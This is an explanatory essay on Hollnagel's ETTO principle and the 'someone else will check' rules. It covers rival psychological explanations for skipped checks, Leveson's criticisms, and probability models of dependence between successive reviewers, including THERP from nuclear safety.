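# Hollnagel's ETTO Rules and the Assumption That Someone Else Will Check

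## Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness rules and layered review

Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who studies industrial safety, argues that in ordinary work people and organisations practically always trade the effort they put into preparing and checking a task against the effort they put into getting it done. He calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) principle. He also collected rules of thumb that people use to justify saving effort, such as "it looks fine" and "it normally works". Two of these ETTO rules concern other people's checks: "it has been checked earlier by someone else" and "it will be checked later by someone else". They matter wherever several people examine the same work, as when two nurses check a dose of medicine, or when an employee, a manager and a compliance officer review a document drafted by an AI system. If each relies on the others, they can all sign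 off on the work without anyone having examined it properly.

### The trade-off

Hollnagel defines efficiency and thoroughness more exactly than people do in everyday speech. Hounsgaard (2018), who works on quality and patient safety in Danish health care and has collaborated with Hollnagel since 2011, gives the definitions in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, a presentation on assessing risk. Thoroughness means carrying out an activity only when one is confident that the necessary conditions exist for it to achieve its objective and cause nothing unwanted. Efficiency means using just enough time, money, materials, staff, or mental and physical effort to achieve the objective well enough for others to accept the result.

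Efficiency and thoroughness compete for the same limited time. Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, a presentation on air traffic safety, described thoroughness as time to think and efficiency as time to do. Thinking covers recognising the situation, choosing and planning, and doing covers carrying out the plan. Someone who thinks for too long neglects waiting work and misses new events, while someone who acts too soon misses preconditions and tends to look for the results they expect. Hollnagel concluded that nobody can maximise both at once, and that an activity with no thoroughness or no efficiency at all cannot be expected to succeed.

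AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of Hollnagel's book, quotes the simplest statement of his principle. When demands for output are high, people reduce thoroughness until they meet their productivity goals, and when demands for safety are high, they reduce efficiency until they meet their safety goals. Hollnagel compares them to a wild bird, which has to lower its head to find food and raise it to watch for predators. He also says that people with more information than they have time to handle leave some of it out, read it less precisely, set it aside in the hope of a quieter period, or ignore whole categories of it.

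By January 2006, Hollnagel had an overview of the ETTO principle on his research pages at Linköping University. Vinson (2006), in *Failures and ETTO*, reproduced its conclusion that success and failure both emerge from the way people adapt to changing conditions, so no single part of a system explains either. Hollnagel set out the idea in full in *The ETTO Principle* (2009), a short book that drew on his work in nuclear power, aviation, software and health care. According to Routledge's summary of the book, he rejects the usual search for "human error" and argues that the adjustments that sometimes end in an accident are the same ones that produce good results the rest of the time.

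### The rules of thumb

Hollnagel groups the rules into individual, organisational and work-related ones. The individual rules are habits of mind that psychologists had already described, including confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the ways people cope with too much or too little information.

Hollnagel's organisational rules are policies, such as meeting production targets and cutting unnecessary cost. Another is negative reporting, under which staff report only what has gone wrong and everyone else takes silence as good news. A further rule is reducing redundancy. An organisation that removes a second inspection because the first seems sufficient makes much the same trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness as an inspector who skims for that reason.

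People who refer to "the ETTO rules" usually mean the work-related group, of which Hounsgaard lists 17. Some are based on appearances ("it looks fine", "it looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y"), some on past experience ("it is normally OK, there is no need to check", "we always do it in this way here"), and some on a shortage of time or resources ("there is no time (or resources) to do it now", "it must be ready in time"). The term "rule" is slightly misleading, since Hollnagel does not suppose that people recite them. People usually decide how much effort to spend based on habit, custom and experience, and the rule is what they might say if someone asked.

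Hollnagel's presentation includes a case from a 1931 textbook on industrial accidents that shows how experience supports such a habit. A circular-saw operator lost a thumb after pushing a board past the blade by hand, although he had a push stick. He had done the same thing about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, without injury, so he had a lot of real evidence that the shortcut was safe.

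Four of the 17 rules involve another person. "If you don't say anything, I won't either" is a tacit bargain, and "I am not an expert on this, so I will let you decide" passes a judgement to someone who is there to make it. The other two are the checked-earlier rule and the checked-later rule. They are the only rules whose users make a factual claim about work that someone else has done or will do, usually out of their sight, whereas a person who says "it looks fine" has at least looked at the work.

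### How the two rules combine

AeroSafety World quotes Hollnagel's explanation of the checked-later rule as "so we can skip this test now and save some time". That reasoning is often sound. Suppose a preparer and a reviewer would each find an error if they checked for it. If only one of them checks, the error is still found and the other saves time. If both check, one of the checks is unnecessary. But if the preparer relies on the checked-later rule while the reviewer relies on the checked-earlier rule, neither checks, and each is wrong about the other.

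A person's excuse for checking less depends on their place in the sequence. The first person can only say that someone later will check the work, and the last can only say that someone earlier already did. People in the middle can say both, so it is easiest for them to do very little without feeling guilty.

Hounsgaard found a sequence of this kind in Danish health care using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, Hollnagel's technique for mapping how the parts of a job depend on one another and comparing work as people imagine it with work as they do it. The sequence ran from a hospital's CT scan through a general practitioner to a specialist spine centre. The general practitioner was supposed to read the full text of the scan result, and the spine centre's physicians were supposed to assess the scan before admitting the patient. In practice, the general practitioner read only the heading,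 expecting it to mention everything that needed action. Hospital staff, following their own agreed procedure, put only the main finding about suspected cancer in the heading and left incidental findings to the text below. The spine centre's physicians normally looked at the referral and the patient's age, not the scan. They had a target of assessing every referral on the day it came, and they explained that the hospital and the general practitioner had already checked.

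An incidental finding that needed treatment could therefore appear in the text of the report without reaching anyone who would act on it. Hounsgaard presents this as a risk in the workflow and doesn't describe any patient being harmed. She also classifies the spine physicians' habit under both the checked-earlier and the checked-later rule, although the reasons she quotes from them mention only earlier checks.

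Hollnagel's book includes an incident in which the earlier check had really taken place, retold in Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009), a review for hospital staff. A company flew sightseers in a vintage aircraft with inaccurate fuel gauges, so the crew had a policy of measuring the fuel directly before flights by dipping the tanks. The main tanks normally held most of the fuel and the auxiliary tanks held a 45-minute reserve, but that day it was the other way round. Someone mentioned this at the briefing but did not stress it. When the pilot asked whether the main tanks had been dipped, the technician truthfully answered yes. Because the pilots knew that someone else had dipped the tanks, they did not do so themselves each time the aircraft flew that day. Shortly after the start of one flight, the engines failed, and the crew could not restart them by switching between the main and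 auxiliary tanks. They made a successful emergency landing.

So the checked-earlier rule can mislead even when someone did check earlier. The pilot learned only that a check had happened but treated this as information about the fuel, when the pilot needed to know how much was in each tank. The answer also became more out of date with every flight, but the pilots remained just as confident in it.

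In a medical case from the book, several physicians treating an accident victim concentrated on a head injury, each assuming that the others were attending to the rest of the patient. They missed a dislocated hip, which lost its blood supply, and the patient eventually needed a hip replacement. Neither rule fits exactly, because the physicians worked at the same time rather than one after another, but they too assumed that someone else was checking.

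In another case, a pathology check caught a wrong diagnosis, but the treatment did not change. A farmer began chemotherapy for stomach cancer before his doctors had seen the final pathology report, because both he and his oncologist were in a hurry to start. The report apparently came back in time with a different diagnosis, lymphoma, which calls for different treatment. But the lymphoma diagnosis was in small type on the second page, the oncologist's original diagnosis was in large type on the first, and the pathologist did not telephone. The farmer died after five months on the wrong drugs. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the oncologist had seen 35 other patients on the day of the farmer's first visit.

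### Why Hollnagel does not call the trade-off an error

Hollnagel writes that a trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness is "never wrong in itself", and he disagrees that cases like these show people should stop taking shortcuts. The trade-off succeeds in the vast majority of cases, and nobody studies those because everyone expected success. In a very few cases it fails, and if the damage is serious, investigators fault people for not having been thorough on the one occasion when, with hindsight, efficiency was the wrong choice.

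He supports this with an example from air traffic control. Controllers handling approaches departed from the official wording of a standard radio instruction, shortening it from about 4.7 seconds to about 3.0. Each arrival takes about 14 transmissions, and more than 50 aircraft arrive per hour at peak times, which makes some 700 transmissions an hour. Saving one second on each frees about 11 minutes of radio time every hour. Hollnagel also cites the work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which staff follow every written procedure to the letter. This slows work enough to serve as a mild kind of strike.

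These arguments work well against blaming an individual for a single shortcut. They are weaker as a defence of shortcuts in a chain of reviewers, because a record of success is poor evidence there. When errors are rare, a document that three people approve without checking will nearly always turn out as well as one that three people read closely. The unchecked documents then add to everyone's experience that the system normally works, so the reviewers could not tell from that record that checking had stopped.

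Hollnagel's position has critics, and psychologists have other explanations for a skipped check, such as social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one's own. Hollnagel's 2009 book does suggest insisting on thoroughness at critical handovers, but he resists treating human variability as a defect. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2025) argue that the usual ways of controlling this variability (training, procedures, design and automation) can become "ironies", psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's word for solutions that make a problem worse. Adding a reviewer could have this effect, because it gives the others one more person to rely on.

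### Layered review

In layered review, several people or systems examine the same output before it takes effect. Suppose an employee at an insurance company asks a language model for a twenty-page report on a supplier. The draft gives the supplier's debts as 4 million euros, but the figure in the accounts it cites is 40 million. The employee, who will be named as the report's author, reads it through, finds it clear and plausible, and leaves the figures to the compliance department. The author's manager knows that the author is careful and that compliance comes next, so reads only the summary. The compliance reviewer sees two approvals, confirms that the report contains the required disclosures, and signs, so the report is approved without any of the three having opened the accounts.

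Only the people in this example use ETTO rules. Hollnagel wrote in 2009 that a machine trades efficiency against thoroughness only if its designers have built that in, and that it then follows an algorithm rather than a rule of thumb. He also thought the trade-off was at least as important among managers as among those who do the work, because managers are often distant from the work and have less information. The manager in the example is in that position, and is also the only person in the chain who can use both rules.

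Redundancy means that two or more checkers perform the same task. It is sequential if they work one after another and parallel if they work at the same time. At the insurance company, three people sign in sequence, but the review has less redundancy than it appears to. If the compliance reviewer's job is to look for disclosures, nobody else checks the figures, even though the author is relying on that reviewer to do so.

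A check is blinded if the checker cannot see the previous checker's findings, and non-blinded otherwise. The manager and the compliance reviewer both make non-blinded checks, since each can see who has already approved the report. Hospitals have the same distinction under other names. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* contrasts independent verification by a second nurse with "primed" confirmation, and warns that a completed record does not show which took place. On the children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, staff had come to use primed checks to satisfy a requirement for two signatures. One nurse there applied the checked-earlier rule to their own past checks rather than someone else's, explaining that a familiar dose needed no fresh check because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

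Hospital writers often say "independent" where "blinded" would be more exact, and the two are worth keeping apart. Blinding is a feature of the procedure, which a manager can order. Independence is a fact about the results: one checker's miss makes another's miss no more likely. In the usual notation, for checkers A and B,

P(B misses the error | A misses it) = P(B misses the error).

Blinding helps because B can no longer rely on what A found. But B may still know that A exists, which is enough for the checked-earlier rule to apply. Two blinded checkers may also share the same training or work from the same misleading page. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports a survey in which nearly half of the nurses agreed that two colleagues sometimes make the same error during a double-check. These answers are impressions and don't measure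 how often this happens. In the insurance example, hiding the two earlier approvals from the compliance reviewer would blind that check, but the debt would still stand at 4 million unless someone also gave the reviewer the job of opening the accounts.

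## Competing explanations of why people skip a check

When the compliance reviewer at the insurance company signs a report without opening the accounts, Hollnagel would say the reviewer is saving effort because two colleagues have already approved it. There are at least four other explanations. The reviewer may try less hard because nobody will know whose check was poor, or may feel that the figures are someone else's responsibility. The reviewer may have stopped watching the author's reports closely because they are nearly always right. Or the reviewer may have forty reports to sign that day and no training in accounts. The signature looks the same in every case, but the remedies differ. For example, making reviewers feel more responsible won't help those who haven't been trained to read accounts.

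### Social loafing

Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) coined the term "social loafing" in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*. They built on an old study by Max Ringelmann, a French professor of agricultural engineering, who had people pull on a rope alone and in groups. One person pulled with an average force of 63 kilograms, but eight people together pulled with only 248, less than four times as much.

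Some of that loss comes from poor coordination, because people pull at different moments and in different directions. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues removed this source of loss by having blindfolded people pull alone while believing that others were pulling with them. People pulled at 90% of their solo strength with one imaginary partner and at 85% with two to six.

Latané and colleagues asked students to shout and clap as loudly as they could. Sound pressure per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in groups of four and 40% in groups of six. These figures are weaker evidence of loafing than they look, because unsynchronised sounds add up in power rather than in pressure, so even people making noise at full strength would produce about 71%, 50% and 41% of the solo level per person. In a more informative second experiment, students wore blindfolds, and headphones that played a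 recording of six people shouting, so one student could shout alone while believing that others had joined in. The researchers concluded that people reduced their effort, on top of any loss from poor coordination.

They explained this by supposing that the experimenter's request puts pressure on the group, which the members divide among themselves. They expected effort to fall with the number of people in the group, N, according to

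effort per person ∝ N^(−t), where 0 < t < 1,

so adding a second person should reduce each member's effort more than adding a sixth. Psychologists have since put more weight on what people expect to gain. Someone whose contribution disappears into a joint result has little reason to work hard, because the extra work will neither change the result noticeably nor earn any credit.

A loafing reviewer still does the check, but less well than when working alone, and not necessarily on purpose. Loafing is easier to justify when reviewing than when shouting, because a second reviewer who finds only what the first found adds nothing, while every extra shout adds to the noise.

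### Diffusion of responsibility

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports an experiment in which people overheard what they took to be someone having an epileptic seizure. Some believed only they could hear it, while others believed one or four other people could hear it too. Those who believed others were present felt less personally responsible and were slower to report the emergency. They could not see the others, so they were not copying anyone's visible calm.

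Diffusion of responsibility affects whether someone regards a task as theirs, while loafing affects how hard they work at a task they have accepted. Diffusion also differs from the checked-earlier rule, which a reviewer uses when they believe a colleague has examined the figures. A reviewer who feels less responsible may have no belief about what the colleague did. Their skipping the check is a choice only in a loose sense, since a person can put off acting without ever deciding not to act. Diffusion should be weaker in an office than in an emergency among strangers, because employers usually assign reviews to particular people.

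### Complacency towards reliable automation

Pilots and others who supervise automated systems sometimes stop watching them closely enough. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, give the usual definition of this complacency, in which a person monitoring an automated system does so less often than would be best and performs worse as a result. Both experts and novices do this, and they do it more when the system is highly reliable.

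But reliability may matter only when something else needs attention. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with several tasks to do were worst at monitoring a system when it was consistently reliable. Reliability didn't affect how well people monitored when that was their only task. On this account, complacent people shift attention from the automated task to manual ones, which may be sensible when the automation rarely fails. Shifting attention this way doesn't require much trust, because a busy person may neglect even a system they distrust.

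To see whether attitudes predict this behaviour, Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would check various automated systems in imagined situations with a high workload. The answers correlated with people's attitudes to monitoring (absolute correlation 0.42) but not with their attitudes to using automation to lighten their work. Answers about imagined situations are weak evidence of what people do, but they suggest that some people have a deliberate policy on how much to check.

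Extending this explanation from machines to colleagues requires the extra assumption that people treat a careful colleague much as they treat a reliable autopilot.

### Lack of time, staff or expertise

The simplest explanation is that the checker lacked the time or skill to do the check properly. Someone with two minutes for a twenty-page report will skim it whether or not anyone else has read it, and someone who cannot interpret accounts may read them and still miss the error. If anyone chose to forgo a proper check, it was whoever set the staffing and deadlines.

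In *Safety-III*, a paper on health care, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson describes how this happens in outpatient surgery. Clinics perform increasingly complex procedures because outpatient care costs less, and they have added staffing ratios, pauses before procedures, checklists and cross-checks to offset the risk. These controls make the work slower and more expensive, so physicians and nurses often waive them to keep patients moving. Units that close at a fixed hour also tend to rush procedures towards the end of the day.

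### Predictions

None of these researchers was writing about two people reviewing the same document, so their explanations need some extending. Suppose A checks a document and B checks it afterwards. The useful comparison is between each person's effort in that arrangement and their effort when working alone with the same amount of work. The checkers are "identifiable" if someone could later tell which of them missed what.

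| Explanation | Whose effort falls | Effect of partner's record and of workload | If each checker is identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTO rules | Both, if each knows of the other's check | Either can reduce effort; most when combined | Partial recovery, at the expense of other work |
| Social loafing | Both | Neither is necessary; a capable partner may make it worse | Large recovery |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Both, and more with more checkers | Neither is necessary | Recovery if each person knows beforehand what is theirs to check |
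| Complacency | B only | A good record reduces effort when other tasks compete | Recovery only if B moves attention back |
| Lack of time, staff or expertise | Neither, compared with working alone | Workload alone | Little or none |

Complacency can affect only B, because it means watching a source less closely when it has a good track record, and A has no earlier output to watch. If A also checks less after learning that B will check next, complacency cannot be the whole explanation. The checked-later rule, social loafing or diffusion of responsibility would each explain A's behavior.

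Workload distinguishes the explanations more clearly. The students who shouted had nothing else to do, so loafing does not depend on competing work. A researcher could therefore give B an excellent partner and plenty of time. If B still checks less than when working alone, neither complacency nor a shortage of time explains it. Hollnagel's account is less definite here, because a good record supports the rule "it is normally OK", but under his principle people also become more thorough again when the pressure for output falls.

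Making people identifiable should work best against loafing. Its effect on diffusion of responsibility depends on when reviewers learn that a check is theirs. A reviewer who is told at the start to verify the debt figure has less reason to assume that someone else will do it, while a signature added at the end may change nothing. An overworked reviewer whose name is on the form will either check as poorly as before or let unchecked work pile up.

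Several of these causes can operate at once, so a result that fits one row of the table doesn't rule out the others. A poor second check alone is weak evidence for any particular explanation, because it is consistent with all of them.

### Can the ETTO principle be wrong?

It is hard to say what observation would count against Hollnagel's principle. If a reviewer skims a report and misses an error, an investigator can say that the reviewer gave up thoroughness for efficiency. If the reviewer reads closely and misses the deadline, the investigator can say the opposite, and if the reviewer reads closely and finishes on time, the investigator can say that the trade-off was a good one. People don't normally recite the rules, so the investigator often supplies one afterwards. Hollnagel's list also includes "there is no time (or resources) to do it now", so even a lack of time or resources, the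 simplest rival explanation, counts as an ETTO rule.

According to Patient Safety Solutions, Hollnagel points out that investigators need a "stop rule" for when to stop asking why, and that this also trades thoroughness for efficiency. An investigator who learns that a reviewer relied on an earlier check may stop there, without finding out whether the reviewer had time to do anything else.

Research on complacency ran into a similar problem. Merritt and colleagues note that some researchers would infer complacency only after an error, which is close to circular because the outcome is part of the definition. One alternative is to compare how often people monitor with how often they ideally should. Others have tracked people's eyes and found that those who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen. Two teams then put the monitoring task in the centre of the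 screen, but this didn't eliminate the complacency. Unlike a label attached after an accident, these measurements test the explanation, because they could have come out differently.

Researchers can test the two rules about other people's checks in the same way. They could vary whether reviewers believe that someone else has checked the accounts, then record whether the reviewers open them and for how long. If the belief makes no difference, the rule does not explain those reviewers' behaviour. Hollnagel's position allows for such tests, because he says that people make the same trade-offs when work goes well. In studying the Danish spine centre, Hounsgaard identified reliance on earlier checks without waiting for an accident. The general principle is harder to refute, largely because time spent on one thing is indeed not available for another, but it predicts little until someone specifies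 which check will suffer and when.

Patient Safety Solutions made a related complaint in 2009, calling ETTO "a great concept looking for a useful application" and comparing it to PET scanning, which spent years in search of a clinical use. The reviewer thought the principle helped to explain past events but would be most useful in designing new processes, by predicting how people would respond to them. The reviewer believed Hollnagel agreed. Layered review is a good candidate for this use, because a manager planning three approvals can ask at each stage what the reviewer will believe about the other two. The manager still can't use the principle to predict how much each belief will reduce a reviewer's effort, which the experiments need to measure.

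### Leveson's criticisms of Hollnagel

*Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) is mainly an attack on Safety-II, Hollnagel's later programme. Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, with "Safety-II", in which it means that as many as possible go right. The white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) sets out the programme. Leveson worked only from Hollnagel's two books on Safety-II, so her criticisms apply to the ETTO principle only where those books share its ideas.

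Leveson and Hollnagel both reject "human error" as a sufficient explanation of accidents. According to Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post prompted by Leveson's talks at an MIT workshop, they disagree about the role of design. Leveson thinks engineers should build in controls that eliminate or reduce hazards, and that an accident means the design was at fault.

Three of Leveson's objections apply to Safety-II and have little bearing on ETTO. One is that Safety-I is a straw man, because industries have always tried to prevent accidents rather than only react to them. Hospitals, for example, do not wait for a crisis before controlling infection. In Hollnagel's defence, Leveson says that workplace safety comes closest to his description and that much of the focus in health care has been on investigating events afterwards. The ETTO principle is about how people work, so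 it could be true whatever safety engineers have done.

She also objects that "goes right" and "goes wrong" are too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while releasing more toxic waste. Hollnagel's definitions of efficiency and thoroughness are more precise, but efficiency still depends on others accepting the result, and their standards may be too low.

Leveson's third objection is that Safety-II lacks a method for anticipating accidents. She regards Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method as a way of describing a process, with no stated model of how accidents happen. Even so, Hounsgaard used such a description to find a gap between three groups of clinicians. *Safety II professionals*, by Provan, Woods and colleagues, offers a broader answer. It contrasts safety management through central control with "guided adaptability" and discusses how the work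 of safety staff could change.

Other criticisms do bear on ETTO. Leveson disputes Hollnagel's statement that preventing bad outcomes makes safety compete with productivity. She argues that accidents are expensive and that people who don't have to worry about causing one can concentrate on working efficiently. This is a good argument about a company's results over several years, but a nurse who spends five minutes on a check still has five minutes less for other patients. Leveson says in the same paper that safety may conflict with time and cost.

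But design can remove some of these conflicts. In her paper on health care, Leveson gives the example of medical tubes shaped to fit only the correct connector, which prevents the error without relying on anyone's vigilance. Universal connectors are cheaper, so a trade-off remains, but the hospital makes it once when buying equipment instead of leaving it to a nurse on every shift. Hollnagel's principle still holds, but it doesn't justify leaving a bad design in place.

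Leveson is also puzzled by Hollnagel's claim that "things basically happen in the same way, regardless of the outcome". A driver who brakes in time behaves differently from one who doesn't. The claim makes more sense if it refers only to a habit. The saw operator had long taken the same shortcut without injury, so the shortcut alone cannot explain why he was hurt that time. An investigator still has to find out what was different, and the ETTO principle does not help with that.

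Leveson accepts much of Hollnagel's description of learning from success but draws the opposite lesson. When people skip a step to save time and nothing bad happens, they conclude that skipping it is safe. She cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that the search for efficiency moves people towards the limits of safe behaviour, which they may discover only by crossing them. Hollnagel proposes that managers monitor variation in people's work and dampen it when it goes in the wrong direction. Leveson replies that somebody must know which direction is wrong, and asks how anyone can be sure that the monitor is correct. In layered review, the monitor is another checker the others may rely on.

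Leveson's most relevant case concerns a patient who did not receive a drug needed before surgery. In her account, the nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and no harm had resulted. This type of surgery was new to the hospital and did require the drug, but nobody told the nurse. The usual handover between physician and nurse did not cover the drug, the electronic record did not specify who should give it, and no procedure required anyone to check. Everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. Investigators applied Leveson's methods only after the third such incident.

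Hollnagel could rightly say that the nurse was following a practice that had always worked, but this gives the hospital little to act on, whereas Leveson's analysis identifies a handover to change and a responsibility to assign. The staff believed that someone else was dealing with it because of how the hospital had organised the work.

### When relying on others is reasonable

Relying on a colleague's check can be a reasonable use of time rather than a lapse, because no organisation has the time for a full check at every stage. Suppose that 1,000 documents contain 20 errors, and that a full check takes half an hour per document and finds 90% of the errors present. The first round takes 500 hours and finds 18 errors, or about 28 hours per error. A second round takes another 500 hours and finds, on average, 1.8 of the remaining two, or about 278 hours per error. A reviewer with other useful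 work may be right to spend most of the second 500 hours on that work instead.

The argument depends on the first check being as good as the second reviewer thinks. If the first reviewer has begun to skim and finds only 30% of the errors, 14 remain. A full second check would then find 12.6 on average, at about 40 hours per error, and would be worth roughly seven times as much per hour as the second reviewer supposes. The second reviewer can't tell this from the signature without rechecking at least some of the documents.

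Reliance is also easier to defend when the two people have different jobs. A compliance reviewer who leaves the figures to an accountant is using the accountant's expertise, provided that an accountant has looked at them. Even then, what is reasonable for the reviewer may not be reasonable for everyone else. Leveson makes this point about the British standard of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", asking who decides what is reasonable when one person profits from a system and another may be injured by it. In the insurance example, the reviewer saves half an hour, but the company will lose money if the supplier cannot pay its debts.

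## How much protection is lost when checks depend on one another

If the compliance reviewer at the insurance company skips the accounts, the company loses little protection if a colleague has opened them, but a great deal if nobody has. The protection from three approvals depends on how much each person still checks and whether all three tend to miss the same errors. Both effects can be calculated, but most of the inputs are guesses.

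### Several checks in a row

Suppose first that the author, the manager and the compliance reviewer each compare every figure with the accounts, and that each finds a share d of the errors. If their misses are independent, n checkers together find

1 − (1 − d)^n.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates how many errors people would find together if each independently found 70%. Two would find 91% and three would find 97.3%. Out of 1,000 wrong figures, one person would miss 300, two would miss 90 and three would miss 27. Cymek adds that people doing the same task can rarely be considered independent, because they usually know that someone else is doing it too.

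If each person instead skips a randomly chosen half of the figures because others are also checking, each finds only 35% of the errors. Two people together find about 58%, and three find about 73%, which is roughly what one person finds by checking everything. With three people, the share of errors found falls from 97% to 73%, and the number that get through rises tenfold, from 27 to 275 in every 1,000.

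But people usually skip what looks routine rather than skipping at random, and the same figures tend to look routine to everyone. If all three checkers skip the same half of the figures, and that half contains half of the errors, nobody can find those errors and the share caught drops to about 49%.

| What each person checks | Two people find | Three people find |
|---|---|---|
| Every figure | 91% | 97.3% |
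| Half the figures, at random | 58% | 73% |
| The same half of the figures | 46% | 49% |

Three people who all skipped the routine-looking half of the figures would find more errors than three who skipped at random if that half contained less than about a quarter of the errors. But they would have to be right about which figures are safe. In the insurance example, a debt of 4 million euros looked as routine as any other number in the draft.

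Two people could also each check a different half of the figures. They would find 70% of the errors for the effort of one full check, compared with 58% if they skipped figures at random. Part of the loss from uncoordinated skipping comes from checking some figures twice and others not at all.

Two checkers together find as many errors as one person doing a full check when each finds 45% of the errors, and three do when each finds 33%. To reach those rates, two people must each check about 65% of the figures, and three must each check about 47%. The company then pays for about 1.3 full checks with two people, or 1.4 with three, to get the protection of one.

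All of this assumes that everyone cuts back. If the author still checks everything and the other two check half, the three together find 87%. As long as one person does a full check, the group finds at least as much as that person would alone.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

Checkers can miss the same errors without relying on one another at all. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved this for repeated searches for faults in a program, and their argument applies to documents as well. Let θ be the chance that a check misses a particular error. Some errors are harder to find than others, so θ varies. If two people carry out the same kind of check without influencing each other, the chance that both miss an error picked at random is the average of θ², and

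average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is what independence would predict. Because the variance is never negative, two checks of the same kind miss at least that many errors, and they miss more unless every error is equally hard to find. An error that the first person misses is more likely to be a hard one, which the second person will probably miss too.

For example, suppose that each checker misses 10% of the easy errors and 50% of the hard ones, and that half the errors are of each kind. Each checker then finds 70% overall. Two checkers miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, so together they find 87%, rather than the 91% they would find if their checks were independent. Three find about 94% rather than 97.3%. Three people who skip the same routine-looking figures are an extreme case, in which θ, the chance that a checker misses an error,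 is 1 for every error in the skipped half.

Littlewood and colleagues also showed that two different kinds of check can catch more errors than two independent checks would, if the errors that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose the compliance reviewer misses 50% of the errors that are easy for the author and only 10% of those that are hard. Each still finds 70%, but together they find 95%. An author who reads for sense and a reviewer who compares figures with the accounts might come close to this. Two people who both read for sense would not, and neither would two AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

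Companies sometimes have two people type the same data and then compare the results. Nakata, in *Improving Human Reliability On Checking*, cites a finding that 10 to 15% of typing errors still go undetected, because both typists can make the same mistake.

### Dependence in nuclear safety analysis

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have had to quantify this problem, because an operator's mistake and a checker's failure to notice it can together cause an accident. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for the US nuclear regulator. The final version followed in 1983.

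THERP has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Let k be the chance that checker B misses an error when nothing about A's work affects B. If A has missed the error, B's chance of missing it too becomes

- k at zero dependence,
- (1 + 19k)/20 at low dependence,
- (1 + 6k)/7 at moderate dependence,
- (1 + k)/2 at high dependence, and
- 1 at complete dependence.

Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these are all versions of one formula, a + (1 − a)k, where a runs from 0 to 1. At the five levels, a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. The results below are for two people who would each miss 30% of the errors alone.

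| Dependence | B misses, if A has missed | Both miss | Two people find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 9% | 91% |
| Low | 33.5% | 10% | 90% |
| Moderate | 40% | 12% | 88% |
| High | 65% | 19.5% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 30% | 70% |

Low dependence between two checkers matters much more when both are good. If each alone would miss 1% of errors and they are independent, both will miss one error in 10,000. With low dependence, they will both miss about six in 10,000, and with high dependence about 50. An organisation that relies on two excellent checkers to reach a very low failure rate will therefore underestimate that rate by the largest factor if it wrongly assumes they are independent.

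High dependence gives the same result as B skipping half the figures at random, which also makes B miss (1 + k)/2 of the errors. Random skipping doesn't depend on what A missed, so their misses remain independent, and more effort from B would solve the problem. But if B misses what A missed because both misread the same ambiguous page, more effort may achieve nothing. Nobody can tell the two cases apart by counting the errors that got past both people unless they also know how well B checks alone.

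Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with a person checking their own tax return. Adding a column of figures again in the same direction is highly dependent on the first attempt. Adding it in the opposite direction lowers the dependence, though a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. Repeating the sums a day later, without looking at the earlier ones, makes the arithmetic practically independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way again, so dependence remains high or complete. When two people do the work, dependence rises as their training, status and responsibility become more similar and as they work closer together in time and place.

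The weights have little evidence behind them. Swain and Guttmann first placed the three middle levels at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way from zero to complete dependence. They dropped this because the step from zero to low was implausibly large, and chose values that gave more realistic answers. They called the new values interim, but according to Yang and Park, analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

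Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from data on student operators running a simulated reactor start-up. For the eight pairs of actions they list, a ranges from about 20% to 100%, always above THERP's moderate level. This is weak evidence that THERP is too optimistic, because each estimate is based on one or two double failures in at most 16 trials, and the list contains no pair without a double failure. The students were also carrying out successive steps of a procedure rather than checking a colleague's work.

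THERP also leaves out the opposite kind of dependence, in which one person's error makes the next person more likely to succeed. Herberger and Boring include this in their comparison of THERP with ordinary probability theory. Swain and Guttmann knew it could happen, since they noted that a checker may take extra care over a novice's work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed a model based on how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action, rather than on what the two actions have in common.

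### What the handbook assumes about checkers

Swain and Guttmann estimated that a person who routinely checks another's work misses 10% of the errors with a written checklist and 20% without written materials. They put the figure at 1% for a checker who takes measurements. They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from factory inspectors, who found between 30 and 90% of defects, and from their own experience in weapons production. Their explanation for missed errors, which is close to the checked-earlier rule, is that a checker who believes the operator is reliable expects the work to be correct and often fails to see an error in plain view.

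For routine work, they advised analysts to assume high dependence between successive checkers and to give no credit for a third. They thought later checkers would expect to find nothing and might regard the task as "make-work". Under the THERP equations alone, however, a third person in the insurance example would raise detection from 80.5% to 87% at high dependence.

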